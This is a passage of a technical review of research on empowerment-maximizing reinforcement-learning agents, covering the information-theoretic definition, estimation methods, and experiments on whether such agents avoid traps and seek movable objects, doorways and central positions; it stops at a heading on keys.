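# How empowerment-maximizing agents behave in experiments: caution, acquisition and whether they come together

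## What is an empowerment-maximizing agent?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. It is high when the agent has many courses of action that each reliably lead somewhere different, and zero when everything the agent does ends the same way. Researchers use empowerment to drive artificial agents that have no assigned task. Such an agent calculates its empowerment in the situations it can reach and moves towards those where it is higher. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced the idea in 2005. Experiments since then have mostly used small simulated worlds, such as mazes, block worlds and simple physics problems, and more recently a survival game.

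Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the position of the agent and of every box in a room. An action is a move the agent can make, and a policy is a rule that says which action to take in which state. Normally the designer also writes a reward, a number that rises when the agent does something useful such as reaching an exit, and the agent looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. An intrinsic reward is one the agent computes from its own situation, without an external goal or score. A familiar example is curiosity, which rewards observations that teach the agent something. Empowerment is also an intrinsic reward, but it depends on the agent's current state rather than on what the agent is learning. Salge,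 Glackin and Polani (2013) accept in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, that an agent with high empowerment therefore has no reason to explore further, even if it knows little of its world.

### Options, counted in bits

The two papers of 2005, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*, begin by criticising utility functions, which designers have to write anew for every system and then adjust by hand. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted something more general. They drew on the board game Othello, where a player does better on average by maintaining "mobility", the number of moves available. They saw the same pattern in the sugar around a bacterium, the status of a chimpanzee in its group and the money in a person's bank account, since having more of any of these gives more options. They hypothesised that a local measure of options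 might guide an animal during its life, because evolution corrects behaviour mostly through death, which is late and sparse feedback. Salge and his colleagues concede in their survey that the evidence for the biological claims is not conclusive, but the experiments with artificial agents do not depend on those claims.

To measure an agent's options, the 2005 papers treat the world as a communication channel. The message is the agent's choice of actions, which the world transmits, perhaps with errors, to the agent's own sensor some steps later. The more accurately one could reconstruct the choice from the sensor reading, the more control the agent had. This measures options better than counting actions does, because different actions can have the same effect and a single action can have more than one.

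Two standard definitions turn this into a number. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits: one bit for a fair coin, two bits for four equally likely outcomes. The mutual information between an action A and a later outcome S′ is the uncertainty about the outcome that disappears once one knows the action:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. An agent that always goes north transmits nothing, however open the field around it. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution over actions could produce, and empowerment in a state s is exactly this capacity:

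E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A can be a single action or a sequence of n actions. For a sequence, n is the horizon, the number of future steps over which outcomes count.

In a deterministic world, each action has one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and the formula reduces to H(S′). This entropy is largest when all possible outcomes are equally likely, which the agent can always arrange by choosing its actions with suitable probabilities. Empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes within reach. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives a small example. On an open grid, four moves lead to four different cells, so empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Klyubin and colleagues add a fifth action, doing nothing, and show that the agent can then reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. That makes 5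 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five, or 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions, so almost all of them end in the same cell as some other sequence.

When moves have random outcomes, empowerment no longer depends only on how many cells the agent can reach. Suppose the agent can still reach the same four cells, but each of its four moves lands in one of them at random. Knowing the move then doesn't help predict the outcome, so empowerment is zero. If each move instead has a 70% chance of reaching its intended cell and a 10% chance of reaching each of the other three, empowerment is about 0.64 bits. Similarly, an agent that has no idea where it is on an infinite grid cannot predict what its position sensor will show after any move, so by its own estimate it has no control. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. An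 outcome could be only the agent's position, or it could include the position of a box or the contents of an inventory, and this choice can change which states have the highest empowerment.

People expected such an agent both to be cautious and to take things, because death lowers empowerment and movable objects can raise it. Klyubin and colleagues suggest in a footnote modelling a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, which gives log₂ 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. A box that the agent can see and push increases the number of distinguishable outcomes and so raises the value nearby. The zero for death is a reasonable modelling decision, but an experimenter has to build it into the simulated world before any agent can respond to it.

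### Having options and using them

The maximum in the formula ranges over what the agent could do. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv explain this with a thought experiment in which they remove the agent's controller and study the "empty shell" that is left, the body and its possible effects. "The agent's behaviour" can therefore mean either the distribution p(a) that achieves the maximum, which exists only inside the calculation, or the policy by which the agent actually moves. The literature does not always distinguish the two carefully.

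In the two-step grid, there are 25 sequences of two actions and 13 cells to reach. An agent that chose its actions at random would end up back where it started in 5 cases out of 25 and two steps north in only 1. The distribution used to calculate empowerment gives each cell the same probability. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that in a deterministic world it does this by weighting each sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same place. An agent that followed this distribution would explore the cells evenly, but an agent that maximizes empowerment does not have to follow it. It may instead find the cell from which it can reach the most others and stay there without visiting them.

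The simplest rule for maximizing empowerment is greedy. For each available action, the agent predicts the next state and computes its empowerment, then takes the action with the highest result. Klyubin and colleagues applied this rule in 2008 to a standard control problem, a cart with a pole hinged on top. At every step, the controller could push the cart with 10 newtons in either direction. For each push, it calculated the resulting state from the known equations of motion, examined all 1,024 sequences of ten further pushes, and measured how much they could influence the final angle of the pole. It then made the push with the higher result. The controller looked eleven steps ahead and had no plan and no instruction to balance the pole.

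The other way is to give empowerment to an ordinary reinforcement learner as its reward. The agent then seeks the policy with the largest long-run sum of empowerment, usually with later steps discounted slightly. This agent and a greedy one can behave differently, for example in a small room joined to a large hall by a narrow corridor. Empowerment is low in the corridor because an agent there can do little except go forward or back. A greedy agent whose horizon does not extend to the hall will turn round at the corridor's mouth, whereas the reinforcement learner can accept some low-empowerment steps to reach the hall. The greedy agent turns back only because its horizon is too short, though an observer might call it cautious. Mohamed and Rezende acknowledge this limit of greedy choice but use it as the simplest strategy.

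### Computing it, sampling it, bounding it

For small worlds there is an exact method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which engineers developed in 1972 for communication channels. It begins with equal weight on every action sequence. Each sequence then gets a score, d(a), which measures how far its outcomes differ from the average outcomes of the whole weighted mixture:

d(a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) log [ p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s) ]

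The algorithm multiplies the weight of each sequence by exp d(a), rescales the weights to sum to one, and repeats. This shifts weight from redundant sequences to those with distinctive results, and the weighted average of the scores converges to the empowerment of the state.

Considering every action sequence quickly becomes impractical. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of length five and nearly ten million of length ten. The method also needs the probability of every outcome of every sequence, and worlds with movable objects have a great many outcomes. Mohamed and Rezende say the amount of computation is proportional to Nᴷ × S², for N actions, K steps and S states. If the state is a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels, S is 2⁴⁰⁰, a number with 121 digits. The survey by Salge and colleagues describes an early method by Anthony and co-workers that reduces the computation by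 keeping only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and building longer sequences from their endpoints.

Sparse sampling, which Salge, Glackin and Polani introduced in 2014 for their block world, is cruder and much faster. It works when the world is deterministic. It runs m random action sequences through the model, counts the different end states, and takes the logarithm of that count. A state that a random sequence reaches with probability p appears in the sample with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, so the estimate approaches the true value from below and never exceeds it. In a test with ten equally likely outcomes, well under 50 samples were enough. More are needed when some outcomes are much likelier than others. If one outcome has a probability of 91% and nine others have 1% each, their formula predicts that 100 samples will find fewer than seven of the ten. The end states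 that the method misses will tend to be those that require one particular sequence of moves. Sampling also makes the agent's choices slightly random, which Salge and colleagues found helpful in some cases.

Both methods presuppose a model of the world. Mohamed and Rezende, then at Google DeepMind, found a way to do without one for the estimate, starting from the fact that mutual information is symmetric. Instead of asking how well the action predicts the outcome, one can ask how well the outcome reveals the action:

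I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

Nobody knows the last term exactly, but a neural network can try to guess, from the first and last state, which actions the agent took in between. Call its guess q(a | s′, s). A wrong guess can only make the actions look less recoverable than they are, so the following holds for any q:

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log q(a | s′, s)

This is the variational lower bound. A source network proposes action sequences, the environment turns them into outcomes, and a decoder (the network q) infers each sequence from its outcome. The bound equals the true mutual information when the decoder is perfect. Training alternates between the two networks. The decoder learns from past behaviour by supervised learning, and the source shifts towards sequences that the decoder can recover while staying as varied as possible. At the end, a third network estimates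 the empowerment of any state in a single pass.

Mohamed and Rezende checked the bound against the exact calculation in rooms of at most 400 states, with images as input and a horizon of five steps. Empowerment peaked in the same places under both methods, and in a world of two connected rooms the approximate and exact values had a correlation of 1.00. These results are reassuring for small static rooms, where the exact answer is available, but they are weaker evidence about large worlds, where a weak decoder will make a state seem to have few options because it fails to recognise them. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the method as a baseline for a simulated ant in a walled arena, but the training was unstable and the ant hardly moved.

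### Fixed sequences, reactive policies and skills

In nearly all the early work, the agent's options are open-loop: sequences of actions fixed in advance and carried out regardless of what the agent observes. A closed-loop option is a policy that reacts to observations along the way. The difference is considerable on a slippery floor, where only a closed-loop option lets the agent correct its course after a slip. A fixed sequence of fifty actions is also of little use in a game with moving enemies. Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, but they noted an example by Philippe Capdepuy in which it increased empowerment. Ji and colleagues prefer the closed-loop version because it measures what a reinforcement learner can actually do.

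Once the options are policies, it becomes important to say whose control one is measuring. In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), Ji, Myers, Levine and Eysenbach credit Capdepuy with a distinction between potential and effective empowerment. Let Z be a code that selects one policy from a set π, and let S₊ be a state the agent later visits. The effective empowerment of the set is the information that the code carries about that later state:

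E_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | s), when the agent follows π

Potential empowerment is the maximum effective empowerment over all possible sets of policies, so it depends only on the state. Effective empowerment also depends on which policies the agent has, so an unskilled agent can have little of it even in a state with high potential empowerment.

This clears up a common confusion with skill discovery, a popular line of research in which an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours, or skills, without external reward. The training resembles the variational method. The program draws a code at random, the agent acts on it, and a classifier tries to predict the code from what happened. The agent earns reward when the classifier is right, so each code comes to stand for a recognisably different skill. Some skill-discovery papers use the term empowerment, and their methods do increase effective empowerment.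 But they usually train the agent from one starting state, or small variations of it, and the reward isn't based on whether that state is a good place to start.

Suppose every episode begins in a storeroom with a locked door and a key on the shelf. A skill learner may well take the key if a trip outside makes one of its codes easier to recognise, but it earns nothing for picking up the key and waiting at the door, where many trips have become possible. An agent that maximizes potential empowerment earns its reward for reaching that position. When a skill learner picks up an object, the object is part of some skill's outcome, so this is weak evidence about what an empowerment maximizer would collect. Skill learning is still useful in practice, because a set of skills that works from a given state gives a lower bound on that state's potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues build on this in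 SEE, an algorithm that trains a second policy to seek out good starting points.

### Planners, learners and what to look for

The word "agent" is used loosely in this literature. In the 2005 maze and box experiments, Klyubin and his co-authors computed the empowerment of every cell and drew a map, with no agent moving of its own accord. Many of the early agents that do move are planners with a correct model of the world. The cart-pole controller, for example, had the equations of motion. For the 2014 block world, Salge and his co-authors state that they assume an exact causal model and full knowledge of the current state, because they were more interested in the effects of empowerment than in how an agent might acquire its knowledge. Such a planner can predict what lava does without touching it. If it avoids lava, that shows what the objective favours under perfect information, but leaves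 open whether an agent could learn the same restraint without dying often along the way.

An agent with an imperfect model can also avoid a region for the wrong reason. Salge and colleagues observe that an agent may mistake a region for a noisy one because it has not explored it enough to predict what happens there. The agent will then estimate that its empowerment there is low and stay away, even though the region might have been useful to it.

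Caution and acquisition are best defined by what an observer can see. Caution means that the agent avoids traps, death, loss of control or moves that it cannot undo. Acquisition means that it takes or holds keys, tools, materials or positions that enlarge what it can do. Neither word implies an attitude such as fear or greed. Judging either behaviour requires a comparison with other agents, since an agent that stands still also avoids lava, and one that moves at random will sometimes step on a key. A high estimate of empowerment is no substitute for observing the behaviour. Ji and colleagues warn that in continuous worlds with little noise, trivial movements can carry almost unlimited information. An agent could raise the estimate by twitching in many distinguishable ways, so they also measured outcomes such as the ant's distance from the ball and the number of achievements in the survival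 game.

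## Do these agents avoid traps, death and loss of control?

In the best-known control experiments, agents that maximize empowerment keep their balance and avoid places where they would be stuck. But few of those simulated worlds contain anything that could kill the agent. For example, a pendulum that hangs straight down is in no danger, and an agent that swings it upright may prefer the position where its pushes have the most effect. Other experiments do contain hazards, such as Mohamed and Rezende's lava and predator worlds and the survival game Crafter. Knowing why a bad state has low empowerment helps distinguish avoiding harm from preferring control.

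### Two ways to score zero

An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave. Every sequence of actions there has the same outcome, so the state has zero empowerment, as does the dead agent in Klyubin and colleagues' footnote. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with death and describe maximizing empowerment as a natural drive to avoid dying.

Randomness can also bring the score to zero. If an agent that dies reappears at random in one of 16 places, its actions have no influence on where. The score is zero too in a region so noisy that actions make no difference, whether or not the region is dangerous.

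A restart doesn't always lower the score, though. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) computed empowerment for a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid. When the taxi delivers its passenger, the episode ends and the program puts the taxi back in the centre. With a passenger on board, squares near the destination scored higher, partly because the agent could choose whether to trigger the jump to the centre. A death that returned the agent to a fixed, distinctive place could raise the score in the same way.

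The same paper has a three-state example that shows what happens next to a trap. Call the states "safe", "edge" and "dead", and the two actions A and D. At the edge, A keeps the agent where it is and D kills it. In the safe state, A keeps the agent there with a probability of 90% and moves it to the edge otherwise, while D takes it to the edge with a probability of 80% and kills it otherwise. Jung and colleagues convert empowerment into an effective number of outcomes:

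| Horizon | Safe | Edge | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.71 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 2.17 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 steps | 2.02 | 2 | 1 |

The edge scores 2 at every horizon because the agent there can either stay or die, and the calculation counts death as an outcome like any other. At a horizon of one step, the edge therefore scores higher than the safe state. Suppose an agent in the safe state weighs each possible next state by its probability. At a horizon of one step, A and D are worth practically the same, about 0.80 bits each, although D kills the agent one time in five. At two steps, A is worth 1.11 bits and D still 0.80. The agent's caution in this example therefore depends on looking at least two steps ahead, except at the edge, where it chooses to stay alive at any horizon.

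The example also shows that empowerment does not measure how dangerous a place is for a careless agent. At the edge, 31 of the 32 sequences of five actions end in death. An agent that picked among all 32 at random would have an effective number of outcomes of 1.14. Empowerment does not reflect this risk, because the maximization puts half of the weight on the one sequence that the agent survives.

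### Why the upright pendulum scores highest

The standard test of a preference for control is a pole that swings from a motor at one end. Write φ for its angle from upright, u for the motor's torque, m and l for the pole's mass and length, g for gravity and μ for friction. The equation of motion that Jung and colleagues use is

φ̈ = (mgl sin φ + u − μφ̇) / ml²

Near the top, gravity pushes the pole further in the direction it already leans, so small differences in torque grow, while near the bottom it pulls the pole back and the differences stay small. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* that gravity helps the system reach other states from the upright position.

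The same torque moves an upright pole much further than a hanging one. For a 1-kilogram, 1-metre pole without friction, a torque of half a newton-metre applied for one second moves the pole about 30 degrees if it starts upright and about 6 if it starts hanging. The opposite torque moves it equally far the other way, so the two results are about 60 degrees apart for the upright pole and 12 for the hanging one. An observer with slightly blurred vision could therefore tell many more torques apart by their effects on the upright pole.

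Jung and colleagues have to add artificial noise to blur the results of the agent's actions. If they add too little, every torque has a distinguishable result and all states look equally good. The agent can no longer tell its actions apart if they add too much. They say they know of no better way to set the noise level than trial and error. They also chose the horizon for each task informally, as the shortest one that had the desired effect. Adjusting the settings until the agent behaved as they hoped weakens the claim that balancing follows from the objective alone.

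An upright pole is the easiest to knock over, for the same reason that it gives the agent high empowerment. An agent that only tried to avoid danger could let the pole hang.

### Pendulum, bicycle and acrobot

In their first set of experiments, Jung and colleagues used a greedy agent and gave it the exact equations of motion.

The pendulum's motor could exert at most 5 newton-metres, about half the torque needed to hold the pole horizontal, so the agent had to swing the pole back and forth to gather energy. With five torques to choose from and a horizon of three steps, it considered 125 sequences from each next state. In a 20-second run, it swung the pole up without detours and held it there, and Jung and colleagues say that it did so consistently. They also calculated the optimal controller for the explicit goal of reaching the upright position as fast as possible and staying there, and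 it behaved almost identically. This is strong evidence that the agent balances well, but the task contained no harm for either controller to avoid.

The bicycle experiment comes closer to a test of death, because once the bicycle tilts by more than 12 degrees it has fallen and no action has any effect. The bicycle moves at 10 kilometres an hour, and the agent keeps it up by shifting the rider's weight or turning the handlebar. The horizon was again three actions, each lasting four simulation steps. Jung and colleagues started the bicycle at tilts of up to 10 degrees to either side, already tipping at up to 30 degrees per second, and counted a run as a success if the bicycle had not fallen after 20 seconds. The agent succeeded from a wide range of these starts, and in many of the failures no rider could have prevented the fall. Starting upright, the agent recovered from a roll of 20 degrees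 per second to one side but not to the other. Jung and colleagues traced this difference to sampling error, and the agent recovered on both sides when they took more samples.

Here the agent does avoid an absorbing state. It is harder to say how much this is due to the zero score, because the bicycle may also be easier to control when it is upright, as the pendulum is. Runs in which a fallen bicycle could right itself would separate the two explanations, but Jung and colleagues did not include any. They also did not run another agent on the bicycle, so we can't tell from how many of the starts a simple steering rule would have kept it upright.

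The acrobot is a two-rod model of a gymnast that hangs from a bar and can apply force only at the hips, which makes it hard to swing up into a handstand and stay there. The agent looked five actions ahead, considering 243 sequences, and managed both. Two of its three actions applied full force in one direction or the other, which is enough to swing up but too coarse for balancing. Jung and colleagues therefore added a third action, "balance", which applies a controller they had designed for the handstand. This controller is useless far from the handstand, so the agent found its own way up. But the stability at the top came largely from the controller, and the agent had only to recognise when to use it. Jung and colleagues ran no comparison agent for this task either.

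Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks suit the method. They call them "survival-type" scenarios, in which the agent has to keep away from dead states, and say it would fail if the goal were to hold the pole at an oblique angle. They also say the method works with such short horizons because the physics is smooth. Even a few steps from the bottom, the score already rises toward the top. If the agent cannot detect a trap until it is one step away, however, the score does not change in advance.

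### Agents that learn the dynamics

For the pendulum, Jung and colleagues also tried an agent that began with no knowledge. It fitted a statistical model to the transitions it experienced and updated the model every ten steps. When the model's prediction was uncertain, the agent raised the score of the next state towards the highest possible value, so it favoured unfamiliar states.

This agent reached the upright position after about 250 steps and behaved steadily after 3 episodes of 500 steps each. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm that received the explicit goal, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the space of angles and speeds. It then did somewhat better than the empowerment agent at that goal. The comparison isn't quite even, because RMAX had to learn the costs as well as the motion and used a cruder model. The raised scores matter more for the question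 of caution. Exploring a pendulum carries no risk, but in a world with pits, the same bonus would draw the agent towards a pit until it had learned what happens there, possibly by falling in.

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, used neural networks instead. They estimated one-step empowerment with a variational lower bound, summed it along the agent's path, and trained a policy to maximize the sum. After training, the policy doesn't need to calculate empowerment. On the pendulum, where they supplied the equations, they report that the policy "reliably" swings the pendulum up, but they give no success rate and no comparison with another agent. In their map of the scores, the best speed is low at the top and close to the maximum halfway up, a detail that would be hard to specify by hand.

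In the other tasks, the agent learned a model from its sensor readings. A ball in a box could move in any direction, but the walls absorbed any push against them. Under a random policy the ball tended to get stuck at the walls, whereas the trained policy brought it to the middle. Within the central area, it showed no preference among positions too far from the walls for it to reach one in time. Four balls sharing a box also kept away from the walls, and they collided less often than balls that moved at random, although they stayed closer together. These comparisons with random movement isolate an effect of the training. The balls avoid loss of control, since a wall does nothing to a ball except absorb its pushes.

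In the last task, the agent controlled a simulated two-legged robot. The benchmark's usual reward penalizes falling and tilting the head, because a robot has to balance before it can walk. Karl and colleagues removed this reward, and the robot still learned to balance. They attribute this to the fact that a robot that has tripped can move its legs but can no longer affect much else. Its empowerment on the ground is therefore low but not zero, so the robot is avoiding a partial loss of control rather than death. They don't report how often it fell or how any other agent did on the task.

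### What held up in 2020

Zhao and colleagues tested how dependably these methods work by comparing their own with those of Mohamed and Rezende and of Karl and colleagues on a ball in a box and a pendulum. All three methods brought the ball to the middle, but only Zhao and colleagues' method consistently stabilised the pendulum. Karl and colleagues' method had produced a map of empowerment close to the calculated one, so a roughly correct estimate was not enough for dependable behaviour. The result calls for some caution because Zhao and colleagues had a stake in the outcome and because Karl and colleagues had worked with the pendulum's exact equations. Still, the test did not reproduce the "reliable" swing-up that Karl and colleagues reported in 2017. In 2026, Ji and colleagues found that training with Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable, which is further evidence that the earlier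 methods are not dependable.

The new method does without a decoder that guesses the agent's actions. It approximates the state at the end of the horizon as a matrix times the sequence of actions, plus noise, and a neural network learns the matrix for each starting state from experience. For a channel of this form, the capacity has a known formula:

E(s) = max ½ Σ log(1 + σᵢ pᵢ)

Each σᵢ is how strongly one independent combination of pushes moves the final state, and pᵢ is the share of a fixed total force that goes into that combination. On the pendulum, the scores settled after about 200,000 steps and the policy after about a million. The method also worked when the agent saw only 64-by-64-pixel images of the pendulum. Mohamed and Rezende's method, given the same images, did not give the upright position a high score. With a good enough estimator, then, an agent that learns from raw images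 can still achieve the swing-up that Jung and colleagues obtained with given equations.

Zhao and colleagues made more informative comparisons in a version of the cart-pole task where the agent has to swing the pole up. They trained two other agents with explicit rewards, the first for every reduction in the pole's angle and the second only for bringing the pole within 18 degrees of upright. The empowerment agent ended up performing about as well as both, and it learned about as fast as the first.

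They also tried the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a horizon of 64 steps. The empowerment agent kept its body at standing height through test episodes of 200 steps, while a random policy always fell over, though random movement is a weak baseline for a task that requires standing. The episodes had a fixed length, so a fall did not end them, and the agent's only reason to stay up was that it could move freely in both directions from there.

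Their most direct experiment on safety adds empowerment to an ordinary task. A ball has to get from one half of a box to the other through either of two tunnels, a narrow one close to the goal and a wider one further away. The reward is

R = 1 at the goal + β × empowerment

As β, the weight on empowerment, increased, the agent came to prefer the wider and longer route. Only this weight differed between agents, so the comparison is clean. But nothing in the narrow tunnel can hurt the ball, which just bumps into the walls more often and makes slower progress. Zhao and colleagues call the tunnel less safe because the agent has less control there. The set-up is also flawed because the agent collects the empowerment reward at every step until it reaches the goal, so a high β rewards it for taking longer, regardless of how the tunnels differ.

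### Cornered boxes and ghosts

Games have another kind of trap, in which a single move can permanently limit what the player can do. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Suppose an empty room of 5 by 5 squares holds one box, an outcome is the positions of both player and box, and the horizon is long enough to reach every possible outcome. With the box away from the walls, there are 25 × 24 = 600 possible outcomes, or 9.2 bits. Once the box touches a wall, it can only slide along that wall, which leaves 120 outcomes, or 6.9 bits. A box in a corner leaves 24 outcomes, or 4.6 bits.

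In a deterministic world, no move can raise an agent's empowerment over an unlimited horizon, because whatever the agent can reach after a move, it could also have reached before. Moves that the agent cannot undo lower its empowerment, and all others leave it unchanged. With a short horizon, this effect can disappear. For example, an agent that calculates five steps ahead loses no empowerment by leaving a box in a corner if it would need six steps to touch the box again. Avoiding corners also doesn't help if the puzzle requires a box in one. Salge and colleagues give this as the clear case against using empowerment, since the agent will not seek out a goal state in which it has little empowerment.

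In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv (2014) studied a box-pushing game modelled on Sokoban and a predator game modelled on Pac-Man, in which ghosts hunt the player. A fixed horizon is a weakness in both games because the ordinary calculation gives full credit for a position at the end of the horizon, even if the player is certain to be stuck or caught one step later. Their remedy, soft-horizon empowerment, groups action sequences into strategies by how much their possible futures overlap. It also predicts how useful the resulting positions will be, and the player selects a set of sequences that should preserve that usefulness.

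Anthony and colleagues conclude that the method performs "quite well" in both games, although it contains nothing specific to either. Anthony's thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, explains that the predator game shows the agent can choose its actions without an assigned goal, while the box game shows it can choose strategically different ones. The box game is therefore indirect evidence about whether the agent avoids dead ends. A player that wants to keep different strategies open has a reason not to corner a box, but finding varied strategies is not the same result as rarely cornering boxes.

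The ghosts are a danger in the same sense as the bicycle's fall, but they also lower the player's empowerment before they catch it. When ghosts close in from both ends of a corridor, every sequence of moves leads to capture, so empowerment can fall to zero while the player is still alive. Empowerment stays higher at a junction with one free exit. A player that steers towards junctions will therefore often make the same moves as one that steers away from ghosts. A test with ghosts that block the way without killing would show how much of the behaviour is avoidance of death.

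## Do they take keys, tools and central positions?

In small simulated worlds, empowerment is usually high beside movable objects, near keys and at doorways. Agents that maximize it go to such places, and in some experiments they also pick up a key or a tool. But much of the evidence consists of maps of empowerment values, with no acting agent. Other results come from planners or trained policies. Some of the trained agents were also rewarded for finishing a task, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret, because an agent whose task requires a key will learn to take it whatever other rewards it receives.

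### Fixed and movable boxes

Klyubin and colleagues produced the first such maps in 2005 by placing one box on an endless grid, with no task for the agent. On open ground, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits. A box that cannot move blocks some routes, and empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. For example, an agent directly west of the box cannot enter the box's cell. It also cannot reach the cells four and five steps to its east, because walking round the box takes two extra steps.

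A box that the agent can push has the opposite effect, and Klyubin and colleagues call it "an extra reservoir for empowerment". The agent can still reach the same cells, but an outcome now includes the box's position, and the agent can often reach one cell with the box in different places. If the agent again starts just west of the box, moving east and then north pushes the box one cell east, while moving north and then east takes the agent to the same cell without moving the box. Over five steps, this raises empowerment near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of agent and box positions.

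The result depends on what the agent can sense. When the sensor left out the movable box's position, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. Pushing the box never slows the agent down, so the agent's own position carries no information about the box. Empowerment around the fixed box stayed the same, because that box changes where the agent can go. A movable object therefore attracts this kind of agent only if the designer counts the object's position among the outcomes.

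Mohamed and Rezende repeated the comparison in 2015 with images as input, following a version in the survey by Salge and colleagues. They estimated empowerment over five steps with their variational lower bound. In an empty room, empowerment was almost uniform except close to the walls. It was lower around a fixed box, higher near a movable one, and highest around a row of four movable boxes. Like the earlier results, these are maps of empowerment, computed without a task reward. Mohamed and Rezende argue that images remove the need to choose a state representation by hand, since the agent takes account of every object it sees. But the designer still decides what appears in the image, and an object left out of it would matter as little as the box that the 2005 agent could not sense.

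Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates against exact values only in rooms without movable boxes. In the two-room world, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values but an R² of 0.90, which suggests that the two differed somewhat in scale or level. A greedy agent uses only the ranking of the states, so it would make the same moves with either set of values.

### Central cells, doorways and a predator

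In their second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment across a maze of 10 by 10 cells. With a horizon of one step, a cell's empowerment depends only on how many of its sides are open, from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits in a cell with no walls. With a horizon of ten steps, it ranges from about 4.5 to 6.41 bits, and an agent in the best cell can reach 85 of the 100 cells. Cells with a short average distance to all the others, measured along the shortest paths, tended to have high empowerment, so a longer horizon increasingly favours places that are central to the whole maze.

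Mohamed and Rezende found the same tendency in their simpler maps. Empowerment was highest at the centre of a large room and of a cross-shaped room, and near the doors in a world of two rooms. In a large room, however, an agent need not prefer the exact centre, because all cells far enough from the walls have the same empowerment.

Klyubin and colleagues warned that empowerment and average distance would no longer correspond if a predator entered the maze. A central cell is of little use to an agent that is about to be caught. Mohamed and Rezende tested an agent with a predator, though in open space. Both are spheres that roll on a surface with friction in a three-dimensional physics simulation. The agent controls the force on its own sphere, and the state consists of both spheres' positions, velocities and angular momentum. If the predator catches the agent, the agent is moved to a random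 location. Empowerment was highest away from the predator, and the agent learned to escape.

The agent in this experiment acts without a task reward. Its choice of position depended on the threat, which a fixed preference for the centre would not explain. But Mohamed and Rezende illustrate the agent's escape with traces of the two paths, and they don't report a capture rate or compare it with another agent. So we know that the agent moved away, but not how reliably this kept it from being caught.

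*The Geometry of Empowerment* (October 2026) tests whether a trained policy seeks a central position. Ji, Myers, Levine and Eysenbach computed the empowerment of each cell in an empty 5-by-5 room, then used these values as the only reward for Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action. The policy went to the centre of the room and stayed there.

Their calculation uses closed-loop skills and has no fixed horizon. It considers the agent's state at a random future time, and a discount factor γ sets how far ahead that time is on average, which is one step for γ = 0.5 and 19 steps for γ = 0.95. Ji and her co-authors used both values to map empowerment in a room of 8 by 8 cells, divided by a wall with a narrow opening. Empowerment was high in the opening and in the middle of each half with the shorter time scale, and highest around the opening with the longer one.

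A theorem in the same paper explains the attraction of such bottlenecks. Imagine that the agent wants to reach a particular future state and makes repeated attempts from the same starting point. It can pick a skill at random for each attempt, or it can commit to one skill. The theorem equates potential empowerment with the average saving from commitment, for the best set of skills:

E(s) = average of [ log (expected attempts with random skills) − log (expected attempts with the chosen skill) ]

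If eight skills always lead to eight different states, an agent that picks skills at random needs eight attempts on average to reach a given state, while an agent that uses the correct skill needs one. On a log scale, this reduction is log₂ 8 − log₂ 1, or 3 bits. At an opening between two rooms, an early choice between left and right greatly affects which states the agent can reach soon, so committing to a direction avoids many attempts.

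The preference for doorways also appears in a continuous world. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning*, trained an agent in a square with sides of 40 units that contained three rooms. The agent could move up to 10 units in each direction per step and returned to its previous position if it hit a wall. Each episode lasted ten steps. The reward was a rough approximation of one-step empowerment:

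reward = spread of predicted next positions over random actions − error in predicting the result of the agent's own action

The reward was high near the doors, and the trained policy moved there from elsewhere in the rooms. The agent had no task reward, so this is good evidence that the approximation makes an agent wait at doors. It is weaker evidence about empowerment itself. The first term measures average distance rather than information in bits, so two distant destinations can produce a higher reward than many distinguishable ones close together.

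Another result in the same paper makes waiting at doors harder to interpret. Magrans de Abril and Kanai trained a separate curious agent whose reward was high where its predictions were poor. They added a second reward term for situations where knowing the agent's next action helped to predict the state. With a large weight on this term, the curious agent also gathered at the doors. Movement near a door is hard to predict because a small difference in position or direction decides whether the agent passes through or hits the wall, so the agent had a reason to practise there. An observer who saw only the two agents' positions could not tell which was seeking more options and which a better model.

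### Keys

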